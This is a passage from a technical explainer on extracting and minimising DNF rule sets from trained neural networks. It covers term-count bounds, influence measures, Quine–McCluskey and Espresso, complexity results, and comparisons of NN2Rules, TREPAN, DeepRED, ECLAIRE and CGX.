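| Random | 2ⁿ/(log n · log log n) | between 2ⁿ/n and 2ⁿ/log n |

### Real inputs are not uniformly random

All these approximation results count every row of the truth table equally. Real data occupy a small part of the table, so the results can overestimate or underestimate how many terms the DNF needs.

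An approximation with a low error rate over all rows may still be useless in practice. With ten measurements and three thresholds each, only about one row in a thousand can occur, so a DNF with ε = 0.001 could be wrong on all of them.

Deleting long terms carries the same risk. A term with w conditions holds for a fraction 2⁻ʷ of all rows in the table, so if a DNF has 4,000 terms, those with 19 or more conditions together cover less than 1% of the rows. Blais and Tan use this observation safely in a proof, but in a rule set for real applicants, a term with 19 conditions might describe the most common kind of applicant.

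Real data can also make the problem easier. If 21 inputs always agree, majority and parity both reduce to the single condition x1. Real inputs are seldom so closely related, but the DNF can give either answer for any combination of inputs that cannot occur, which can allow fewer and shorter terms. A network may therefore need a shorter DNF on the inputs it will actually receive than the worst-case numbers suggest.

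### Few relevant inputs mean few terms

If a function depends on only k of its inputs, we can apply Pippenger's pairing argument to just those k, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ terms are enough however large n is. A function of five relevant inputs never needs more than 16 terms, which is below the limit of 18, though the terms may have up to five conditions. With ten relevant inputs, the maximum is 512.

Few trained networks ignore an input completely, because training seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero. It is more useful to measure how much each input matters. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses the standard measure, *influence*, which is the probability that flipping an input changes the output when the other inputs are chosen at random. In the three-input neuron, flipping x1 changes the output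 unless x2 and x3 are both true, so its influence is 3/4. Flipping x2 changes the output only when x1 is false and x3 is true, so its influence is 1/4. The influence of x3 is also 1/4.

Influence also bounds the error from ignoring inputs. We can always fix the dropped inputs at some values that change the output on at most a certain share of rows, which is half the sum of their influences. We halve the sum because replacing an input with a random value flips it only half the time. Dropping x3 from the neuron should therefore change the output on at most 1/8 of rows. If we fix x3 as false, the neuron fires exactly when x1 is true, which is wrong on one row out of eight.

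The *total influence* is the sum of the influences of all inputs, which is 1.25 for this neuron. A function with low total influence can still need a long approximate DNF. O'Donnell and Wimmer describe a monotone function whose total influence grows only as fast as log n, although any DNF that agrees with it on 99% of rows needs at least 2^(cn/log n) terms for some constant c. An approximate DNF is short when a few inputs have almost all the influence, because dropping the others causes few errors.

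### Which kind of function do trained networks compute?

Several experiments indicate that training does not produce typical functions. If it did, DNF extraction would be hopeless for any function with 20 or more relevant inputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The researchers set the weights at random many times and recorded which function the network computed. All the functions that came up often were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their truth tables briefly.

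In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias affects what networks learn. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

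The researchers also weakened the bias toward simple functions by starting training from more widely spread weights. These networks usually learned functions more complex than the target and made more errors on simple targets. Networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, so a faithful rule set for such a network may be shorter than one for the task itself.

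But a function can be simple in this sense and still need a long DNF. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the function's list of 128 outputs, as a stand-in for the length of its shortest possible description. Parity and majority can each be described in one line, but with seven inputs, parity needs 64 terms, the most possible, and majority needs 35.

In a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) measured DNF length directly, using two-layer networks whose weights into the hidden units can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit computes one term, and the output is either the OR of those terms or its negation. A function's complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest such DNF. With four inputs, 100 million random settings of the weights produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions, and functions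 with short DNFs tended to appear far more often. Parity functions were rarer than other functions of the same DNF length.

Mingard then trained networks of this type on seven inputs, with and without *weight decay*, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. When the target was the parity of four of the inputs, a network with weight decay learned exactly the eight terms of the minimum DNF. When the target was the parity of six or all seven inputs, networks without weight decay never did better than chance on new inputs, however much data they had, and adding weight decay did not fix this.

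This is the most direct evidence that training favours short DNFs, but the design of the networks explains part of the result. The networks are DNFs written as networks, so a penalty on non-zero weights is almost the same as a penalty on the number of conditions. An ordinary network can represent majority with one neuron, so a penalty on its weights would not steer it away from majority.

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, come closer to ordinary training. They used gradient methods to train networks on *read-once* DNFs, in which each variable appears only once, as in "x1 or (x2 and x3)". Training produced compact solutions whose neurons lined up with the terms of the DNF, even though many other networks would have fitted the data equally well. So when a task has a short DNF of this kind, training can find it.

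Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a network trained on a real task computes anything like parity on many inputs, since networks tend not to learn such functions even when trained to. It could still compute something like majority, because many tasks consist of adding up evidence from many inputs. The wine classifier in the memory experiment had roughly this kind of task. For such networks, we should expect the exact DNF to be very long and a much shorter approximate DNF to make most of its mistakes on inputs where the evidence is nearly balanced.

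The truth tables in the seven-input experiments had at most 128 rows, and no function of seven inputs needs more than 64 terms. None of these studies measured how the minimum DNF grows with the number of inputs in networks trained on real data. The bias also doesn't guarantee simplicity, because networks can memorise random labels, and a network that has memorised them may need about as many terms as a random function. The size of the DNF therefore has to be estimated separately for each network.

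### A procedure for estimating the size

The steps below require only that you can run the network on chosen inputs. They give upper and lower bounds on the number of terms and are worth doing for both classes.

1. **Count the conditions.** After choosing thresholds, count the yes-or-no inputs, n, and work out how many combinations can occur. The DNF never needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. If its output on impossible inputs doesn't matter, it also never needs more terms than there are possible inputs with the output "true".

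2. **Measure the influences.** Draw 3,000 random inputs, run the network on each, and run it again with each condition flipped in turn. For 30 conditions this takes 93,000 runs. If flipping a condition never changes the output in 3,000 trials, its influence is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Then repeat the measurement on real records, leaving out flips that create impossible combinations. An input can have little influence on random rows and a great deal on real ones. Ghoukasian and Kratsios estimate influence from recorded pairs of inputs that differ in one place, which is the alternative when nobody can query the model.

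3. **Find an upper bound.** Rank the inputs by their influence on random rows and decide how many to keep. If k inputs remain, 2ᵏ⁻¹ terms are enough, and half the summed influence of the others limits the error over all rows. The error on real records needs a separate check. A small k also makes the later computation feasible. Ghoukasian and Kratsios found that a standard program for shortening DNFs exceeded a three-hour limit on some full truth tables, while their method, which gives the same program only a few influential inputs at a time, finished.

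4. **Find a lower bound from the total influence.** Blais and Tan prove that a DNF with s terms that is true on a share μ of all rows has a total influence I of at most 2μ · log(s/μ). Rearranged, this means that s is at least μ · 2^(I/2μ). For the three-input neuron, μ is 5/8 and I is 1.25, so s is at least 1.25, which means two terms. For parity on 20 inputs the formula gives exactly 524,288. For majority on 21 inputs, however, it gives only seven, so a low result doesn't mean that the DNF is short. This step requires the influences from uniformly random inputs.

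5. **Check whether short terms can work.** The total influence of a DNF is at most the number of conditions in its longest term, a result that Blais and Tan credit to Kazuyuki Amano. They add that changing a function on a share ε of the rows changes its total influence by at most 2εn. With 20 inputs, three conditions per rule and 90% fidelity over all rows, the network's total influence can therefore be at most 3 + 4 = 7. A higher value rules out such a rule set, whatever the number of rules.

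6. **Look for inputs that cannot share a term.** Take two inputs with the output "true" and keep only the conditions on which they agree. Any term that covers both inputs can use only those conditions. If some input that meets them all has the output "false", no term can cover both. Finding 19 inputs, every two of which conflict in this way, proves that 18 terms are not enough for an exact DNF. Good candidates are inputs that are only just true, where flipping any of several conditions makes the output false.

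7. **Compute the minimum DNF of a slice.** Fix all but about ten inputs at values from a real record and find the minimum DNF of what remains. Fixing inputs can never increase the number of terms, so the whole function needs at least as many as the slice. For majority on 21 inputs, fixing five inputs as true and five as false leaves a function that is true when at least six of the other 11 are. Its truth table has only 2,048 rows, but its minimum DNF has 462 terms, which is already far above the limit. The program must prove that its result is the minimum, since finding the minimum is hard in general and a merely short DNF gives no lower bound.

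If a lower bound is above the size limit, every exact DNF is too long to read, and the choice is between an approximate rule set and another format. If an upper bound is below the limit, a short enough DNF exists, so any excess length comes from the extraction program. For example, if a program returns 4,000 rules for a network that depends on only six inputs, at least 3,968 of them are unnecessary.

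The limit will often lie between the two bounds. Extraction is then worth trying, and comparing the result with the lower bound shows how much shorter it could still become.

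## Compute an exact DNF and shrink it

Exact extraction first produces a DNF that agrees with the network on every input, then searches for a shorter equivalent. Either step can take too long, and even if both succeed, the final DNF can still have thousands of terms. For a single neuron, one search performs both steps.

### Search one neuron's weights

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used the name SUBSET for a search that other researchers had already used in similar forms. It looks for sets of conditions whose weights make a neuron fire whatever its other inputs are. One example is Craven's five-input neuron, which has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 9.

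The negative weight must be removed first. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) removes such weights by replacing an input with its negation. Since −4·x5 equals 4·(not x5) − 4, the neuron fires when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 4·(not x5) exceeds 13. No condition can now lower the sum, so a set of conditions guarantees firing if its weights add up to more than 13.

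1. Test single conditions. The largest weight is 6, so none passes.
2. Test pairs. The best pair reaches 10, so none passes.
3. Test triples. The three that contain x1 reach 14 and pass. The one without x1 reaches 12 and fails.
4. Test all four conditions together. They pass, but a shorter rule already covers this case, so drop the set.

The triples are the three rules that Craven found. They are the neuron's prime implicants, and because the neuron is monotone once the negation is in place, together they form its minimum DNF.

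With m non-zero weights there are 2ᵐ sets to test. In the earlier paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik judged the full search impossible to implement for this reason. Some researchers capped the number of conditions per rule, but for one of Towell and Shavlik's two DNA-recognition tasks, even the smallest safe cap could have meant testing more than 100,000 sets. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules per neuron and got about 300 rules for each task. On new examples, these rules made significantly more errors than the networks did. Three hundred rules were already too many to read, and Towell and Shavlik expected that matching the networks more closely would take many more.

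A better search doesn't change this much. Peh's *An efficient algorithm for extracting Boolean functions from linear threshold gates* describes a method whose running time, after a short preparation, is proportional to the length of the expression it produces. In the worst case the running time is proportional to 2ⁿ/√n, and the number of terms in majority grows at the same rate. The search is therefore slow only when the expression is long. Even the naive search does tolerably well on majority with 21 inputs, where it tests about 1.4 million sets to find 352,716 terms, or about four sets per term.

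Liu and colleagues shorten the result by allowing formulas that aren't DNFs. Their algorithm splits on the input with the largest weight and finds the condition the remaining inputs must meet when that input is true and when it is false. At every step, it checks whether the condition is a simple counting rule or a simple chain of ANDs and ORs. For Craven's neuron, it gives "x1 and at least two of (x2, x3, not x5)". However, it can miss a short form. A neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and threshold 29 fires when at least three of the first six inputs are true, but the irrelevant seventh input keeps the algorithm from recognizing this rule, so it returns a long nested formula.

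### From neurons to a network

Wurm observes that we can often evaluate even a small network's behaviour only point by point. Tabulating the output for every combination of inputs does this, and it works for any architecture. At a million runs a second, 20 yes-or-no inputs take one second, 30 take 18 minutes, 40 take 13 days and 50 take 36 years.

The alternative is to extract rules for each neuron and substitute them into the next layer's rules. This avoids the truth table, but the intermediate results can grow quickly. If a neuron needs two hidden neurons to be on and each has 50 terms, combining every term of one with every term of the other gives up to 2,500 terms. Ten hidden neurons with ten terms each give up to ten billion. Many of these terms contradict themselves or repeat others, but a simple program has to build them before it can remove them.

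Substitution is also exact only if hidden neurons are either on or off. Liu and colleagues trained networks with smooth activations, treated each neuron as a switch, and kept only terms with at most three conditions. On the 1984 voting records of 232 members of the US Congress, three architectures gave the same rule, which classifies a member as a Democrat if they opposed freezing physicians' fees, or if they voted a particular way on three other issues. The rule is right for 98.3% of the members. A similarly short rule for mushrooms is right for 99.7% of 5,644 specimens.

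These results are impressive for such short rules, but they measure accuracy on the training records, and fidelity to the network could be lower. The length of the mushroom rule also depended on when training stopped. When the researchers trained one network further, lowering its error measure from 0.0026 to 0.0009, the extracted rule grew to more than 20 conditions under the same cap, and because the task had not changed, the extra length came from the network.

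### Merge the terms: the Quine–McCluskey method

A full DNF or a list of substituted terms is usually much longer than necessary. The standard exact way to shorten it is the Quine–McCluskey method, which repeatedly merges terms that differ in a single condition. The table below applies it to the three-input neuron that fires when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. Each term lists the values of x1, x2 and x3, and a dash marks an input that the term ignores.

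| Stage | Terms | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| True rows | 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Every row merges with at least one other |
| After one merge | 10–, 1–0, 1–1, 11–, –11 | The first four merge again, and –11 has no partner |
| After two merges | 1–– | Nothing is left to merge |

The terms that cannot merge further are the prime implicants, here 1–– (x1) and –11 (x2 and x3). The method then selects the fewest prime implicants that cover all the true rows. Only x1 covers 100, and only "x2 and x3" covers 011, so the minimum DNF needs both.

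The selection is not always so easy. Take the function that is true unless all three inputs are equal. It has six true rows and six prime implicants, such as "x1 and not x2", each covering two rows. Every row has two prime implicants to choose from, so none is indispensable. Three are enough:

- x1 and not x2
- x2 and not x3
- x3 and not x1

But the following four also compute the function, and deleting any one of them would leave a row uncovered:

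- x1 and not x2
- x3 and not x2
- x2 and not x1
- x2 and not x3

A program that stops when it can't delete any more rules may therefore return a DNF that is too long. Most of the theoretical difficulty in shrinking a DNF comes from the *set-cover problem*, which is to choose the fewest sets that together cover a list of items.

When merging, the method may use rows that cannot occur, but the selected terms don't have to cover them. If the row 010 never occurred, the three-input neuron would reduce to "x1 or x2", so its second rule would have one condition instead of two.

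### Settle for a nearly minimum DNF

For larger functions, programs usually don't guarantee a minimum DNF. The simplest shortcut is greedy selection, which repeatedly takes the prime implicant that covers the most uncovered rows. On the example above, it may return three or four terms, depending on how it breaks ties.

Allender and colleagues note that greedy selection never uses more than about n times as many terms as the minimum for a function of n inputs. The size of the greedy result therefore also gives a lower bound on the minimum. If greedy selection from all the prime implicants returns 400 terms for a function of 20 inputs, the minimum is at least 20, and no exact DNF meets a limit of 18 terms. They also construct functions for which the greedy result is longer than the minimum by a factor proportional to n.

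Espresso, which Robert Brayton and colleagues developed for chip design in the 1980s, avoids listing all the prime implicants. It starts from any DNF and repeatedly shrinks terms to the rows that only they cover, expands them in a different direction, and deletes terms that have become redundant. Suppose it starts from the four-term DNF above. The term "x1 and not x2" covers 100 and 101, but "x3 and not x2" also covers 101, so the first term can shrink to 100. It can then expand to "x1 and not x3", which covers 100 and 110. The other terms now cover every row that "x2 and not x3" covers, so Espresso can delete it, which leaves the minimum of three terms.

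This is not guaranteed to work on every function. Espresso's capacity depends less on the number of inputs than on the lengths of the DNFs for both classes, because it uses a DNF of the false inputs to check how far each term can expand. The 59,049 terms for approvals in the bank example are still manageable, but with 20 categories instead of ten there would be about 3.5 billion.

### How hard is the minimum to find?

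The answer depends on what the program receives as input.

| Input | Question | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth table | Are k terms enough? | NP-complete |
| A list of all the true inputs | Are k terms enough? | NP-complete |
| Samples of true and false inputs, with the rest free | Are k terms enough? | NP-complete |
| A DNF | Does an equivalent DNF with k terms exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
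| The weights of a network with one hidden layer | Does the network ever output "true"? | NP-hard |

William Masek proved the truth-table result in the 1970s but never published the proof. Allender and colleagues credit Czort with a more readable proof. The version of the problem with samples applies when someone has queried a network on some inputs and wants the shortest rules that fit the answers.

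Starting from a DNF is harder because the DNF can be exponentially shorter than the truth table. Umans showed that this version is one of the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Solving a problem at this level means deciding whether something exists that passes a test in every possible case, here a short DNF that agrees with the given one on all 2ⁿ inputs. Even a fast method for every NP problem would have to handle both the search for a short DNF and the check that it agrees on every input.

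Approximation is of limited help. Allender and colleagues proved that, for some constant γ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm given a truth table can always find a DNF within a factor of n^γ of the minimum size, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. Vitaly Feldman independently proved a similar result assuming only that P ≠ NP. Greedy selection achieves a factor of about n, so a gap remains between it and the n^γ bound.

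Deciding whether k terms are enough is easier when k is small. It takes time polynomial in the size of the truth table if k grows no faster than √n. A fixed limit such as 18 falls in this range once n is large enough, but polynomial time can still be very long.

For networks, Zhou cites *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) for NP-hardness in many cases. Liu and colleagues prove the more specific result in the last row of the table, using only two hidden neurons. Both neurons have the same whole-number weights and add up the ones whose inputs are 1. One neuron fires when the total is at least b, and the other when it is at least b + 1. If the network outputs "true" only when the first neuron fires and the second doesn't, it outputs "true" exactly when the total is b. Deciding whether any input gives that total is the subset-sum problem,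 which is NP-complete.

A network that never outputs "true" has a DNF with no terms. No polynomial-time program that starts from the weights can guarantee a DNF within any factor of the minimum size unless P equals NP, because it would have to recognise these networks. However, the construction with two hidden neurons needs enormous weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, Liu and colleagues can quickly calculate the share of inputs for which the network outputs "true". With many hidden neurons, the problem is hard even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

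### What this means for ten inputs and for a thousand

Because these are worst-case results, they don't rule out solving a problem of any particular size.

With ten inputs, the truth table has 1,024 rows and there are 59,049 possible terms. A computer can list all the prime implicants immediately, and a modern set-cover solver will usually find a minimum cover and prove that it is minimum. With 20 inputs, the truth table is still easy to compute, but there are about 3.5 billion possible terms, so a heuristic minimiser may be the only practical choice.

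With a thousand inputs, the truth table would have about 10³⁰¹ rows. "Polynomial time" is misleading for the truth-table problem, because it means polynomial in 2ⁿ, as Allender and colleagues point out. Even a perfect algorithm for that problem would be useless, since nobody could write down its input. A program has to work from the weights or from a DNF, where the other hardness results apply, but those results don't show that a particular network is difficult. For example, if only three of the thousand inputs have non-zero weights, eight rows are enough.

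### An exact extraction from modern networks

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracted exact rules from networks with two hidden layers of six and three neurons. The neurons were *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. NN2Rules divides the inputs into regions in which each neuron is either zero or a fixed weighted sum, rather than treating the neurons as switches. It finds these regions for the first layer, combines them for the next, and continues until it has found where the output is positive.

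In Lal and Mithal's illustration, a small network classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe by colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Both hidden neurons output 1 for medium and big red tomatoes, which makes the network's output positive, and 0 for all others, which makes it negative. The exact DNF has two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big", which a minimiser could merge into "red and not small".

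To combine regions quickly, NN2Rules requires every rule to mention the features in a fixed order without skipping any. Then either two rules contradict each other or one is the beginning of the other, so the program can combine two sorted lists in a single pass. The fixed order also makes the output longer. With the order x1, x2, x3, the three-input neuron needs two rules, "x1" and "not x1 and x2 and x3". With the order x3, x2, x1, it needs four, because a rule can't mention x1 until it has fixed the other two inputs. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into fragments.

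The tests used four public data sets, with numeric features divided into three ranges. The full list contains every rule for the positive class, and the cut list keeps only those that match at least one training record.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules, full | Rules, cut | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, cut | Fidelity, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 85.4% | 85.1% | 99.2% |
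| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 64.7% | 65.4% | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 96.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% |

The full lists have 100% fidelity by construction. For the income data, cutting removes 96% of the rules and changes fewer than 1% of the predictions on test records. Most rules in the full list cover combinations of features that no one in the data has. The training data contain only 1,793 distinct positive cases, so memorising them with one rule each would take far fewer rules than the full list.

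Lal and Mithal conclude that one can safely prune the lists, but this depends on what the lists are for. On test records that the network got wrong, the pruned list agreed with the network 98% of the time for income, but only 53% for nursery admission and 54% for cars. Deleting a positive rule can only turn a "yes" into a "no", so the missing errors are cases where the network wrongly said "yes" and the pruned list gives the correct answer. Someone using the pruned list to debug the network would miss these errors. The percentages are consistent with 17 of 32 errors for nursery admission and 7 of 13 for cars, and such small counts leave the exact rates uncertain. Still, removing 38 of the 280 nursery rules hid a large share of the network's mistakes.

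### Length or search: which fails first?

For networks of this size, the length of the rule list is the first obstacle. All four data sets are small enough to tabulate, and even the income table takes only about a tenth of a second at a million runs a second. The search succeeded every time, but the shortest full list has 182 rules, about ten times the limit of 18. The search for a single neuron is also slow mainly when the answer is long.

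Searching for an exact DNF becomes an obstacle somewhere between 30 and 50 yes-or-no inputs if the network uses them all and has no structure that simplifies the search. The rule set usually becomes unreadable with far fewer inputs. One way around both obstacles is to design the network from the start so that its rules can be read off exactly. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, by Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, takes this approach.

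But 12,802 is only an upper bound on the number of rules the income network needs. The fixed feature order inflates the count by an unknown amount, and Lal and Mithal did not report running a minimiser on the lists. Checking for a smaller set would take little compute. If each rule either fixes a feature to one value or ignores it, this data set allows about 1.2 million rules, few enough to test them all against the table. Greedy selection could then choose among the valid ones. With 108,864 rows, it returns at most about 13 times the minimum number of rules, so a result of more than 234 would prove that 18 rules of this kind cannot reproduce the network. If it returned 18 or fewer, that would show that nearly all of the 12,802 rules came from the extraction method rather than the network.

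## Extract an approximate rule set from a deep network

Exact extraction produced 12,802 rules for a network with only nine hidden units. For larger networks, researchers usually accept rules that match most of the network's outputs. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs, while decompositional methods also use its hidden units. Both rely on a program that learns rules from labelled examples, and the choice of that program often affects the size of the rule set more than the choice between the two types of method.

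### Learn rules from the network's answers

The simplest pedagogical method has three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs, usually its training data.
2. Replace the correct answers in the data with the network's outputs.
3. Train a decision tree or a rule learner on the relabelled data.

A common choice for the third step is C5.0, a program by Ross Quinlan that grows a decision tree and converts it into rules. It picks the condition that best separates the classes, splits the data on it, and repeats this within each part. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule.

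If every split in the tree halves the training examples, 1,000 shrink to about eight per group after seven splits, so the last conditions in a rule rest on very little evidence. But the network can label any number of new inputs, so when too few training examples reach a point in the tree, TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path and runs the network on them. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs before each split. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so some of the generated inputs may be combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage.

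TREPAN also chooses where to split next. For each leaf n, it estimates the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and the share of those on which the tree matches the network. It then splits the leaf with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

Each split in a TREPAN tree can use a single condition or an M-of-N condition. TREPAN stops splitting a node when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

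On four tasks, TREPAN's trees had about 9 to 12 splits and matched the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had ten splits and was right 91.4% of the time. A tree that C4.5 learned directly from the data had 155 splits and was right 90.3% of the time.

These trees are shorter than the equivalent DNFs. A split on "at least 3 of 6" stands for 20 terms, and a path through two such splits on different inputs stands for 400.

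### Learn rules one layer at a time

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with any number of them. DeepRED works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every hidden unit.
2. Learn a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if h1 > 0.6 and h2 > 0.3, then fire".
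3. For each condition in those rules, such as "h1 > 0.6", learn another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat until the conditions concern the inputs.
5. Substitute each layer's rules into the next, deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

REM-D, a later version, uses a better tree learner and substitutes the rules earlier to save memory.

The substitution makes the rule set grow. Suppose a network computes the three-input neuron's function, "x1 or (x2 and x3)", with two hidden units. Unit h1 is high when x1 or x2 is true, h2 is high when x1 or x3 is true, and the output fires when both are high. The paths in a tree never overlap, so the tree for h1 might give "x1" and "not x1 and x2". The tree for h2 might start with x3 and give "x3" and "not x3 and x1". DeepRED combines every rule for h1 with every rule for h2:

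| | h2 is high: x3 | h2 is high: not x3 and x1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 is high: x1 | x1 and x3 | x1 and not x3 |
| h1 is high: not x1 and x2 | not x1 and x2 and x3 | contradiction |

Three rules remain, although two would be enough. "x1 and x3" and "x1 and not x3" could merge into "x1", but DeepRED doesn't merge rules.

More layers make this much worse. Suppose the output rule has two conditions, and every condition has two replacement rules with two conditions each. Before any deletions, one substitution gives 4 rules with four conditions each, a second gives 64 rules with eight, and a third gives 16,384 rules with sixteen.

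*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which replaces a rule's whole if-part at once. This avoids DeepRED's multiplication of the numbers of replacement rules for the conditions within a rule. ECLAIRE labels each training example by whether h1 and h2 are both high, then learns a single tree that predicts this label from the inputs. Here the tree would probably split on x1 first, because x1 matters most, and give two rules, "x1" and "not x1 and x2 and x3". ECLAIRE adds the numbers of replacement rules for separate if-parts, so if another if-part takes five rules, the total is 2 + 5 = 7.

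ECLAIRE also treats each hidden layer separately. It learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer, then rewrites them directly in terms of the inputs, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. If each of three layers gives ten rules and each rule's if-part takes four rules over the inputs to describe, the final set has 120 rules, which vote on the class. But the set may describe the same behaviour three times.

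Replacing whole if-parts cannot shorten a DNF that has to be long. The bank's approval rule, for example, needs 59,049 terms whatever method a program uses to find them. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so with a few thousand examples ECLAIRE would return a shorter rule set that is wrong for some applicants.

### How four rules became thousands

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested these methods on a task with a known, short rule set. They generated 1,000 inputs, each with ten random features between 0 and 1. The correct output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two features after rounding, so it is true when exactly one of them is above 0.5. Four rules, two for each class, describe the target, and each rule has two conditions. The network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units.

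The table shows the results for this task and five others, averaged over five train/test splits. "C5.0" is the pedagogical method, and "DeepRED" is a variant of DeepRED that uses C5.0 instead of C4.5.

| Task | C5.0: rules, fidelity | DeepRED: rules, fidelity | REM-D: rules, fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1, 53.0% | 9,150, 88.1% | 3,337, 88.2% | 87, 91.4% |
| Breast cancer: receptor status | 22, 93.0% | 4,141, 92.3% | 1,573, 92.3% | 48, 94.7% |
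| Breast cancer: tumour type | 13, 89.3% | 599, 89.3% | 71, 89.4% | 30, 89.4% |
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 58, 85.4% | 5,143, 81.0% | 3,617, 81.1% | 396, 87.4% |
| MiniBooNE (particle events) | 151, 94.1% | 263, 86.4% | 1,183, 87.3% | 1,485, 94.6% |
| Letter recognition | 468, 60.3% | 16,203, 4.1% | 13,144, 4.0% | 1,219, 55.7% |

The XOR network classified 96.6% of test inputs correctly, so its exact rule set would be longer than the target's. The four target rules would have matched the network on those same 96.6% of inputs, more than any of the extracted sets did. Nearly all of the extracted rules were therefore unnecessary for the fidelity they achieved.

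On XOR, the averages for DeepRED and REM-D overstate the typical result. The standard deviations, 16,010 rules for DeepRED and 6,281 for REM-D, are far above the averages. With five runs, this is possible only if a single run produced more than two thirds of the method's rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to substitution, because small changes in the training data change the trees a lot and substitution multiplies the differences.

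C5.0 failed on XOR for another reason. Splitting on either the first or the second feature at 0.5 leaves the output as uncertain as before, so no single split looked useful and C5.0 returned one default rule. The researchers had expected pedagogical methods to fail on this task because these methods ignore the hidden layers.

Later results point to the tree learner instead. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaces the trees with an optimiser that penalises every additional rule and condition. Its method, CGX, has a pedagogical version and one that also uses the hidden layers. The second version starts from the pedagogical rules, uses each hidden layer to learn where those rules are wrong, and adds a rule only if it raises fidelity.

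| Task | ECLAIRE: rules, fidelity | CGX, outputs only: rules, fidelity | CGX with hidden layers: rules, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 87, 91.4% | 3.6, 92.4% | 3.6, 92.4% |
| Receptor status | 48, 94.7% | 4.2, 93.7% | 5.9, 94.7% |
| Tumour type | 30, 89.4% | 5.2, 89.1% | 6.8, 89.6% |
| MAGIC | 392, 87.4% | 5.0, 90.4% | 7.4, 91.5% |

On MAGIC, seven or eight rules matched the network more closely than ECLAIRE's 392, which is the strongest evidence that the size of ECLAIRE's rule set came from the extraction method. The average number of rules is well below the limit of 18 on every task, although the rules for the two breast-cancer tasks have about four or five conditions each instead of three. The hidden layers added at most 1.1 percentage points of fidelity on these tasks, which is less than the variation between runs.

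The XOR result also illustrates Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma. The 3.6 rules gave the correct answer on 96.7% of inputs but matched the network on only 92.4%. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. They disagreed on 7.6% of inputs, and the rules were wrong on 3.3%, so the network was wrong and the rules were right on at least 4.3%. The rules describe XOR well, but someone using them to find the network's mistakes would miss those cases.

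### When more rules buy little

On the larger tasks, ECLAIRE's extra rules added little fidelity. On MiniBooNE, it reached 94.6% fidelity, compared with 94.1% for pedagogical C5.0, but used ten times as many rules and took 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules would still give a different classification from the network for about 7,000 of the 130,000 recorded events.

Letter recognition has 26 classes, and the network was right 95% of the time. ECLAIRE's 1,219 rules matched it on only 55.7% of examples. Letting ECLAIRE treat the inputs as one more layer raised this to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules. The tree learner was again partly responsible for the poor match. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another standard tree learner, the pedagogical method matched the network on 85.2% of examples with 1,094 rules. ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with 3,706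 rules, or 88.8% with 4,800 when it could also use the inputs as a layer. No set of 18 rules can be enough here, because some letters wouldn't have a rule. Even the smallest of these sets has about 42 rules per letter, so a reader would have to study one letter at a time.

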